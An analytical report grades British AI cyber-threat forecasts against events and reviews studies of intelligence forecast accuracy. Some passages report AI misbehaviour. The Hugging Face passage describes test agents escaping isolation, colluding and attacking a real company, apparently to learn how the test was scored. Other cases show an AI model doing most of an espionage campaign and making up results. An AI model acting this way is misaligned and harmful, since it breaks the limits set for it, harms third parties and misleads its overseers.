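In the Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI capability scores 1 out of 5, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and only 2 in Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. The threats are very different despite the same capability score because more people can get hold of capable models in Open Frontier.

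In both slow scenarios, AI progress slows only after 2028, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive advances come from 2029 onwards. These four scenarios therefore differ little in AI capability before the middle of 2028, two years after the Government Office for Science published the set in June 2026. An analyst forecasting two years ahead could largely ignore the choice between them, though a department buying equipment that has to last until 2035 would need to consider it.

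The Government Office for Science calls its five scenarios "tools for exploring uncertainty" and denies that they are predictions, but they still contain some. In all five, including the slow ones, AI systems outperform experts in cyber security by 2030. That claim can be scored, because if it turns out to be false, none of the scenarios will have described the future correctly. The office also lists findings that apply across the set, including that AI systems will "likely" operate with more autonomy by 2030. Little else can be scored, including any single scenario, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

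Departments can introduce errors when they use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care used only three, all with high AI capability, because it wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a plan that works in all three may look safer than it is because officials have left out the scenarios in which AI progresses slowly. The department has also, in effect, forecast AI progress without giving a probability.

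The scenarios also include no new UK government intervention, so that officials can test policies against them. If the policies work, the future should differ from the scenarios, and that mismatch would be a sign of success. The Government Office for Science used measurements of task horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, but warned that they come from structured fields such as software engineering and don't directly measure messier work or how quickly people adopt AI.

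### Testing the models

Direct tests replace some of this speculation with measurement. In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote that there were not yet universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics of AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have since begun testing advanced models for governments.

In a typical cyber test, evaluators give a model software tools and a goal, such as reaching a file on a protected machine, and record how far it gets. AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists a study in which the institute tested seven large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, on two custom-built cyber ranges. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI measured how well the models carried out long sequences of steps. This can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail result would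 miss, such as a model getting through half of an attack when earlier models managed a quarter.

The result measures AI capability, but it may be too low if attackers have better tools than the evaluators or spend more time and money on each attempt. It may be too high if the range has no defenders who notice the intruder and respond, or if its designers made sure that a way in exists. Forecasting what a model will be able to do in two years also requires extrapolating from today's result.

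Tests are quick, though, which matters because NCSC publishes its assessments well over a year apart. In 2026, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats, and NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a companion post. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported both alongside AISI's findings on Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISI had judged Mythos "at least capable of autonomously attacking" small targets. Horne warned that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security, but said its ability to find flaws in code could ultimately help defenders.

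The advice to businesses changed much less than the test results. techUK reported that the government recommended the same steps as for traditional cyber attacks, such as involving the board and getting a basic security certificate. This fits the NCSC's view that AI mostly exploits familiar weaknesses. A test result can therefore make a warning more urgent without changing the recommended steps.

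AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. AISI linked the post to its finding that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, were making rapid progress in realistic attack scenarios. It said that organisations could act now to "help retain a defender advantage" as AI improves. "Retain" implies that defenders are currently ahead. Tests of how well models attack cannot establish this alone, because the advantage also depends on how well organisations defend themselves and how quickly they fix flaws.

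The tests' effect on NCSC's formal judgements is less clear. The November 2026 assessment doesn't list model tests as a separate source, although the results could reach the analysts as expert input from elsewhere in government. When NCSC calls an attack "likely", an outsider can't tell whether a model's good result on a cyber range moved the estimate by 20 percentage points or not at all.

### Which projections can be scored

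The methods differ most in what they leave for someone to check later.

| Method | Probability | Date | Can someone score it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-source judgement | Usually, as a yardstick term | Yes: 2025, 2027 or 2028 | Partly, after defining the terms |
| Stated assumption | None given for the breakthrough | Same period as the assessment | Only with an agreed test; if it fails, the forecasts that depend on it are void |
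| Scenarios | None for each scenario | 2030 | Only claims that all the scenarios share |
| Model tests | A success rate on test tasks, not the chance of an attack | Date of the test | Evaluators can repeat the test, but there is no forecast to score |

Some official warnings fit none of these rows. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) said they expected the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but gave no likelihood term or end date. The agencies would be right if the change came after five months, and could still defend their warning if it came after 20. NCSC's "unlikely to 2027" is more useful to a planner because events could count against it.

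Horne co-signed the statement, and five months later NCSC published projections to 2028. The two are compatible if the projections are provisional, since the Five Eyes cyber security agencies also warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. In December 2026, the month after the new assessment, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI had changed "the risk calculus" for all of them. A warning like this can reach readers long before the next assessment, but they also need to know which of the November judgements it changes, and the old and new probabilities for each.

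NCSC could make its forecasts easier to check by saying in advance how the results of model tests would change them. For example, it might say that it would move fully automated attacks from "unlikely" to "likely" if a model completed an entire attack on a defended cyber range without human help. Analysts would still have to judge whether attackers could get the model and would use it, but outsiders could check whether NCSC revised its forecast when the evidence arrived.

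## Published AI threat assessments checked against events

Three British assessments of AI and cyber attacks are now old enough to compare with events: a government paper from October 2023 and the NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025. Their cautious judgements about automation have mostly been right. The clearest error was about which attackers would benefit from AI. The most prominent judgement, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, can't be shown to be right or wrong.

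The grades below are unofficial, since no published scorecard of these assessments seems to exist. They are based on the original wording and public evidence up to November 2026. A judgement is "still open" if its period may not have ended, and "impossible to resolve" if public evidence cannot settle it as worded.

| Published | Judgement | Likelihood term | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out |
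| October 2023 | AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | More likely than not | Borne out for cyber attacks |
| October 2023 | Less skilled attackers carry out attacks once beyond them | Almost certain | Borne out |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out on public evidence |
| January 2024 | Exploit work and movement through networks still rely on human expertise | None | Contradicted in part |
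| January 2024 | Only attackers who are already capable gain in those areas | Highly likely | Probably contradicted |
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Impossible to resolve |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Still open |
| May 2025 | Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner | Almost certain | Still open, probably right |
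| May 2025 | AI improves existing techniques rather than creating new ones | Highly likely | Still open, right so far |
| May 2025 | AI-enabled tools reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Borne out early |

### The October 2023 forecasts

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* shortly before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. DSIT judged that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025.

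The hardest test of that judgement was a spying campaign described in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsors the group responsible, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, so the operators had to check its claims. The attack was therefore heavily but not fully automated, and DSIT's judgement held even if "by 2025" includes the whole of that year.

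DSIT also expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. GTG-1002 fits that forecast, because the group mostly used ordinary hacking tools and the new element was how much of the work Claude did with them.

DSIT's third claim was that AI would almost certainly let less skilled attackers carry out attacks they previously could not. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a ransomware seller apparently could not have written the more complex parts of the ransomware without Claude. One such case is enough to make the claim true, so "almost certain" was a fairly safe forecast.

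### January 2024: who would gain, and how soon

In January 2024, NCSC judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. On the public record, that judgement held. No public case from 2024 comes close to GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, about nine months after the forecast period ended, and called the first documented large-scale attack to run mostly without human intervention. But the public record is a poor guide here, because the capable states that NCSC thought best placed to use AI in advanced ways are also the best at hiding what they do.

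NCSC also expected malware, exploit development and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) to keep relying on human expertise "in the near term". If that means the two years the assessment covered, it ended in January 2026. People directed the GTG-1002 campaign throughout, but by Anthropic's account Claude did much of the flaw-finding and lateral movement. NCSC had predicted only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, even for the most capable states, which was too low for at least one group by September 2025.

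The claim about who would benefit has fared worse. NCSC judged it highly likely that any limited gains in these areas would go only to attackers who were already capable. The ransomware seller of August 2025 was not already capable, and malware development is one of the areas NCSC named. The evidence is one company's account of how a criminal used the company's product, so it only probably contradicts NCSC's judgement.

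Later cases make the seller look less like an exception. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) summarises a study by the American security company CrowdStrike of four attackers active between May and August 2026. The least skilled of them had limited knowledge of security but used an AI coding tool and freely available instructions to get into government and private networks. Those attacks don't count against the January 2024 judgement, because they came a few months after its two-year period ended.

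The uplift table in the same NCSC document forecast a "moderate uplift" in tools for novices, which conflicts with the text and is closer to what happened. A defender and a critic of the assessment could therefore both quote it accurately.

NCSC's headline judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of cyber attacks and heighten their impact over two years. NCSC set no minimum increase, so a single extra attack would make the claim about volume literally true, but most readers would have expected a noticeable rise. NCSC's own test was whether attacks grew in volume, complexity and impact, which suggests checking the forecast against its records.

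### What NCSC's incident counts can settle

NCSC's annual review covers the 12 months to the end of August. It gives the number of reports NCSC received, the number of incidents serious enough for its staff to help with, and how many of those incidents were "nationally significant". In 2025, that label covered the top three categories of severity. The second-highest, "highly significant", was for incidents that could have had a serious impact on essential services, according to Security On Screen's *NCSC* (2025).

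| Annual review | Reports received | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 371 | – | 4 |
| 2024 | – | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 (press figure) | – |

TRT World's *UK facing increased hostile activity in cyberspace, security official warns* (2024) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives most of those for 2025, as well as the figure of 89. A forum post, Advania's *NCSC annual review 2025* (2025), gives the number of highly significant incidents back to 2022, when there was one. The 2026 figures are from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

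The 2025 review appeared to support NCSC's judgement. NCSC handled almost the same number of incidents as the year before, 429 compared with 430, but it rated 48% of them as nationally significant, up from 21%. That change in ratings accounts for the entire rise of about 130% in nationally significant incidents. Highly significant incidents rose by half.

In the 2026 figures, reports rose by 6%, incidents handled fell by 21%, and nationally significant incidents apparently fell by 61%. Whether attacks seem to have increased therefore depends on which figure someone chooses.

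The figure of 80 is also hard to reconcile with what NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference a few months earlier, in April 2026. He said the country faced four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At least 30 weeks of the review year had passed by then, so that rate implies some 120 incidents with five months still to go.

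The NCSC may have changed its definition or started counting related intrusions as one incident. Horne may also have been repeating an old figure. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (Infosecurity Magazine, June 2026) reports his April disclosure as the 204 incidents from the previous review. Neither ITPro nor techUK, which both give the figure of 80, explains what "nationally significant" covered in 2026. Until someone confirms that the definition stayed the same, the apparent fall is not evidence that serious attacks became rarer.

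Press reports also introduce errors. In a June 2026 lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank, Horne said NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives the period as the year to May 2026. Computer Weekly (2026) puts the same incidents between January and May, which would more than double the monthly rate. RUSI's version is more likely to be right because it hosted the lecture, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the same period.

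NCSC's counts also depend on who asks for help. The Scottish Government's *Scottish cyber activity report 2026* (2026) warns that organisations still under-report incidents, so an increase in reporting could be mistaken for an increase in attacks. NCSC is also getting better at detecting attacks. Membership of its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack, rose by 52% in a year, according to techUK.

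A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches victims who never contacted NCSC. In the government's survey for 2025/26, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before, when the share had fallen. The share reporting ransomware dropped to 1%, from 3% in each of the two previous years, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. These figures are evidence against a simple rise in attack volume. But the survey counts a business once whether it got one fraudulent email or a thousand, so it could miss a large increase in attempts. It also gives a hospital no more weight than any other respondent, although NCSC's judgement was partly about impact.

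### May 2025: full automation

The judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" could expire at the start of 2027, in May 2027 or at the end of 2027. The May date comes from NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the press notice for the assessment, which refers to "the next two years". On all three readings, the period was still running in November 2026.

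By then, attackers had far exceeded the scale of GTG-1002. From 17 October 2026, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A person chose the targets, set the goals and gave instructions at decision points. The security company Kaspersky described a separate campaign against schools and universities, in which the attackers broke in by hand and brought in an AI agent about two weeks later. The agent took only three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts.

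Google's threat intelligence team told the Australian technology site iTnews in autumn 2026 that it had seen no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, with no human involved (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). But one of the four attackers in CrowdStrike's study comes close. Mynavi News reported that a Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage workflow with one command and stole corporate customers' data from an American software company. If nobody intervened after that command, and the workflow included breaking in, this could count as full automation under a test that allows a single human instruction, although it would still be unclear whether the attack was "advanced".

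The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a more awkward case. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. No hostile actor directed them. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

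The breach is strong evidence about AI capability but much weaker evidence about threat, so NCSC's judgement should remain unresolved. There is a good case that the breach contradicts the judgement's literal wording, which concerns the "development" of fully automated attacks and doesn't require a criminal or a hostile state to carry them out. But NCSC was assessing threat, and its next sentence is about skilled attackers, who "will need to remain in the loop". OpenAI had no intent to attack Hugging Face.

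Events have weakened NCSC's reasoning more than its forecast. Attackers may still want a person in charge to choose targets, avoid detection or catch false results, but since July 2026 it has been harder to argue that they need one for technical reasons. The remaining argument is that the test agents had the resources of a leading AI company, which most attackers lack. In a statement that summer about incidents caused by AI evaluations, NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight of AI systems. He named no company and did not say whether the incidents had changed the chance of automated attacks.

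Time passing without a clear case should normally lower the estimate. Suppose NCSC's "unlikely" meant a 30% chance, spread evenly over the 32 months to the end of 2027. After 19 months without a case, the chance for the remaining 13 months would be about 13%:

1 − 0.7^(13/32) ≈ 0.13

But the risk was probably concentrated towards the end of the period rather than spread evenly, because AI systems improved over that time and attackers took time to adopt them. Given the Hugging Face breach and the attacks of autumn 2026, an analyst making a new estimate in November 2026 would have good reason to put the chance well above 13%.

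### May 2025: speed, technique and access

NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. It did not give an average to use as an exact baseline. iTnews reported that in 2025 attackers on underground forums claimed to have used an AI tool against a widely used product within hours of its flaws being disclosed. That would be faster than the "days" NCSC described, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate, and one fast attack doesn't establish a trend.

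Microsoft found that a group using AI agents sometimes went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. This figure measures how long the intrusion took, not how soon attackers exploited a flaw after its disclosure, and it would be just as short for a flaw that had been public for years. A proper test would take all the flaws that attackers exploited in a year, find the median delay between disclosure and exploitation, and compare it with earlier years. The analyst would also have to decide how to treat flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure.

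The evidence on attack techniques is better. NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". Its 2026 incident records support this, as they contain no new class of attack enabled by AI. NCSC's records are not an independent check on its own forecast, but CrowdStrike came to a similar view. Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, told Korean reporters that the main danger of AI-powered hacking was greater speed and scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

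The result depends on what counts as new. In the same assessment, NCSC described companies' own AI systems as an "additional threat vector" that attackers would almost certainly exploit, for example by hiding instructions in material the systems read. The two statements are compatible if the first covers attacks that use AI and the second covers attacks on AI. An attacker who uses one AI system to trick another would fall under both.

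AI-enabled tools have already reached more attackers, as the forecast said was highly likely. By autumn 2026, Google had seen several groups, including extortion groups, using the same AI attack framework as Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike thought one person in China had probably used it against South Korean financial institutions. iTnews reported that the developer withdrew the original code in October because of misuse, but that copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation.

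### How much depends on one disputed grade

Five of the graded judgements have both a yardstick term and a settled or probable outcome. Using 30% for "unlikely", 85% for "highly likely" and 97% for "almost certain", their Brier scores are:

| Judgement | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of hacking by 2025 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| New attacks by less skilled actors | 97% | Yes | 0.0009 |
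| Advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Gains only for capable attackers | 85% | No | 0.7225 |
| Wider access to AI-enabled tools | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 |

The average is 0.19, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the fourth judgement had gone the other way, the average would be 0.05, which is excellent. The fourth judgement's grade rests largely on one company's report about one ransomware seller, so the averages are weak evidence of British analysts' skill. They also leave out the judgement that ministers and the press noticed most, because nobody can determine whether it was correct.

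### Which date ends the forecast

NCSC's January 2024 assessment refers to "the next two years", "the next eighteen months", "to 2025", "before 2025" and "2025 and beyond". The period a forecast uses can change its grade. The GTG-1002 campaign, for example, dates from mid-September 2025, which is within two years of publication but outside eighteen months. That date falls within "to 2025" if the phrase includes the whole year, but it is too late for "before 2025". If NCSC had used one end date throughout, the campaign would count for or against all of its forecasts on the same terms.

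NCSC judged that criminal markets would almost certainly make better AI-enabled capability available in "2025 and beyond". That time frame is harder to score because it has no end date. Events can confirm the forecast but can't disprove it, since the capability could still become available later.

### Separating AI's share from everything else

Even perfect national totals would not isolate AI's share, so following one group over time is more informative. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and had not seen it use AI tools for intrusions before October 2026. The group then began attacking new kinds of target, including drug and semiconductor companies. According to Meyers in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), hackers working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while the AI framework could exceed 1,500. This is fairly good evidence that AI made the group faster,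 but weaker evidence that it caused more harm, because the group might have expanded anyway and many of the commands may have achieved nothing.

The number of victims is uncertain even for this one campaign. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, fewer than one in 20 of those targeted. It also told reporters that about 140 had been compromised, or about 70% of targets, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

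CrowdStrike also reported about 45 attacks run by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. This suggests rapid growth, but a company that has just learned to recognise a tool will find more of it even if attackers use it no more than before. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures cover only those that its own staff and products detect.

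### When a warning changes the outcome

NCSC publishes its assessments so that people will act on them, and successful action can make a sound forecast look wrong. Suppose an attack has an 85% chance of happening if nobody prepares, and NCSC calls it highly likely. If enough organisations respond to the warning by fixing their systems, the chance might fall to 60%. About 60 of 100 such forecasts would then come true, and NCSC would seem overconfident even though its original estimates were correct.

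NCSC explicitly allowed for the response to its warnings only in its May 2025 judgement on critical systems, which assumes that defences lag or do not change. It is unclear whether the probabilities in its other forecasts also allow for that response.

Some warnings are specific enough to have a clear effect. NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about one recent set of software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each recipient that fixed the flaws removed a possible victim from later counts. General assessments probably have less effect. In the government survey that ITPro reported, only 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, and the share with a board member responsible for cyber security had risen from 27% to 31%. Changes this small are unlikely to explain a large gap between a forecast and the outcome.

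Warnings can also make a forecast look better than it is. An organisation that hears about AI-powered attacks may watch its network more closely and report an intrusion it would once have missed. Reports then increase, as NCSC predicted, although the number of attacks may not have changed. Attackers read public assessments too, and some may adopt AI because an intelligence agency says it works, though this would be hard to detect.

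AI companies can also change the outcome. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002's campaign, which might otherwise have gone further, by closing the accounts it was using. If developers keep finding and blocking attackers, full automation may stay rare even where the technology would allow it. NCSC's judgment that full automation is "unlikely" would then be correct for a reason its assessment doesn't mention.

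### Judgements that run to 2028

NCSC made its next set of dated forecasts in June and November 2026. In his June lecture, Horne said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology in the UK's critical national infrastructure, as quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The Record attributed the judgement to a new NCSC assessment. RUSI's summary uses "likely" instead of "highly likely" and adds that the exploitation will happen "at scale", so a single attempt against one water company would satisfy Horne's wording but not RUSI's.

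The November judgement concerns AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. Reports differ on both the event and its likelihood. ITPro described repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, probably by hostile states. Ransomware is mainly a criminal business, so a state attack meant to destroy equipment might confirm ITPro's version without resolving NCSC's.

"AI-powered malware" could mean malicious software that a person wrote with AI's help, or software that uses an AI model while it runs. Ukrainian authorities have already found an example of the second kind, which got its commands from a large language model, and linked it to the Russian group APT28. Under the first meaning, the forecast is almost certain to come true, because criminals were using AI for coding before 2024, but "highly likely" is a much bolder claim under the second.

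| Judgement to 2028 | Likelihood in public reports | Evidence that would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against known flaws in old technology in UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely; "likely" in one summary | NCSC or an operator confirms an attack, having said beforehand whether one attempt is enough |
| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely; "likely" in one summary | Investigators examine the malware and publish how it used AI |
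| Russia and China use AI more routinely in cyber operations | Highly likely | The share of their known operations that involve AI, compared with a published figure for 2026 |

Accounts of the third judgement also differ. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, Russia and China would use AI "more routinely", whereas techUK wrote that nation states "will be able to use AI" in their operations. Vapor Panda and GTG-1002 suggest that techUK's version was already true when NCSC published the judgement, if their links to China are real. Checking Eastern Eye's version would require a measure of how routinely the two countries used AI in 2026.

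One incident could confirm more than one of these forecasts. If a criminal gang used AI-powered malware to exploit a known flaw in a hospital's old equipment, both infrastructure judgements would come true. Analysts scoring NCSC's record should not count this as two independent successes.

The end date also matters here, because "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year. NCSC published its review on 3 November 2026, so the period would be about 14 or 26 months. An 85% chance spread evenly over 14 months means about an 80% chance within the first year, compared with about 58% if it is spread over 26 months. A hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this year or next would want to know which end date NCSC meant.

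CrowdStrike's 12-month forecast ends earlier, in autumn 2027. According to Mynavi News, the company sees a possibility that attackers with little technical skill will run campaigns on the scale of organised criminals or state-linked groups within that period. However, "possibility" doesn't specify a probability that could be scored.

Horne also warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of cyber incidents, which Eastern Eye placed in the coming months. Later annual reviews could test this if NCSC keeps its definitions constant, but the result will depend on the baseline. The largest recent rise in nationally significant incidents was from 89 to 204. If the figure of 80 for 2026 is right, an increase to 184 would be larger in percentage terms, so NCSC could report an unprecedented rise in a year with fewer of these incidents than it counted in 2025.

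## Accuracy records of intelligence and technology forecasts

Five scored judgements are too few to show how well British analysts forecast AI threats. Thousands of scored forecasts on related subjects, mainly international politics and military technology, give some idea of what to expect, but the results conflict on whether forecasters are overconfident. Canadian intelligence analysts were accurate but too cautious, while security officials from more than 40 countries were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

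### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior Canadian officials. Their finished reports expressed probabilities only in words, but in the internal versions they rated the probability of most forecasts on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10, so the researchers didn't have to guess what they meant by "likely". Two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

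The analysts were right 94% of the time, if any probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event will happen. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew in advance how often the events happened overall, and always gave that probability, would have scored 0.240. The analysts did much better mainly because they were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

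The analysts' calibration was good but less impressive. Their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

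Mandel and Barnes then tested whether a simple correction would help. They made every probability more extreme with this formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. The best value of a was 2.2, which cut the typical calibration error from about 13 points to about 4. If the NCSC were underconfident to the same degree, an event it called "unlikely", at 30%, would have about a 13% chance of happening. But the formula was fitted to one Canadian team's forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before using it.

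The team's good scores could also have come from leaving out forecasts that were hard to score. The main analysis excluded about a third of the reports' 2,315 unconditional forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to convert to a probability or the outcome was ambiguous. Mandel and Barnes checked how much this mattered. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for ambiguous outcomes and was 0.097 when they treated words such as "could" and "might" as 50%, both still far better than 0.240.

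A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. Mandel and Barnes could code 2,013 of them, this time by translating the analysts' verbal probability terms into numbers. Again, the forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination, and the analysts were underconfident. Key judgements were as accurate as the other forecasts, which is some evidence that the analysts' scores didn't come from easy, minor questions.

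### American reports and a prediction market

A US study was less favorable to intelligence forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with an internal prediction market's forecasts on the same questions. The market combines the forecasts of many intelligence staff into one probability. The reports described likelihood in words, so experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market estimated the probability that each report implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates.

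That result depends heavily on how the reports' words were converted into numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that only five analysts did this, after stating their own forecasts. The numbers they assigned correlated strongly with those forecasts, so they may have partly been recording their own views. Their own forecasts were also as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. According to Mandel, this casts doubt on whether the conversion reliably captured what the reports meant.

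It is therefore unclear whether the American reports contained poor forecasts or good forecasts that were badly worded. The difference may not matter much to a minister, who also has only the wording to judge by. An agency trying to improve needs to know which it was, because better wording would not fix poor forecasts.

### Officials who were too sure

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman tested the intuitions of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that various statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were about future events.

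Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of them scored worse than that benchmark. They generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

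The officials also tended to believe whichever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. In a threat assessment, analysts usually judge whether a named danger will arrive, so analysts with the same tendency would overstate its likelihood. Friedman recommends having them compare several possible outcomes instead of judging one.

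Using words instead of numbers made little difference. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. Both terms imply about the same certainty, but officials were wrong nearly three times as often when they used "almost certain". This matters for NCSC's assessments because its analysts used that term most in the May 2025 key judgements.

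### Why the two groups erred in opposite directions

The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, and they chose which forecasts to make. An analyst who had no idea whether a government would fall did not have to give a probability. Friedman's officials had to answer 30 to 40 questions on military, economic and political affairs, many of which must have been outside their fields. They also had much less time, and their jobs did not depend on the answers.

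Question difficulty may explain some of the gap. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and an average score worse than 0.250 suggests that Friedman's questions were hard for the people answering them. But difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder questions.

Review probably also made the analysts cautious. A Canadian analyst's manager checked each forecast, and colleagues and other officials often commented on the draft. An analyst who expects to defend a forecast to sceptical readers has a reason to write "likely" instead of "almost certain", particularly on an important subject. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made caution the norm. The analysts were still willing to say which way they thought events would go, and rarely gave forecasts of 40% to 60%.

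Training also pushes analysts toward caution. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. Such warnings help overconfident people. In Friedman's study, spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, and nearly all of the gain came from more cautious answers. The same reading would presumably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

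Analysts are also underconfident when they make probability judgements in experiments, where presumably no manager edits their answers. Their caution may therefore be a professional habit as well as a result of review. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing each analyst's private estimate, recorded before review, with the published one.

Review doesn't guarantee caution either. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's work on 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in formal US National Intelligence Estimates. Miller found that the early judgements were quite overconfident and later ones were better. These estimates concerned which countries would acquire a dangerous technology, so they are closer in subject to AI threat assessments than the Canadian forecasts are.

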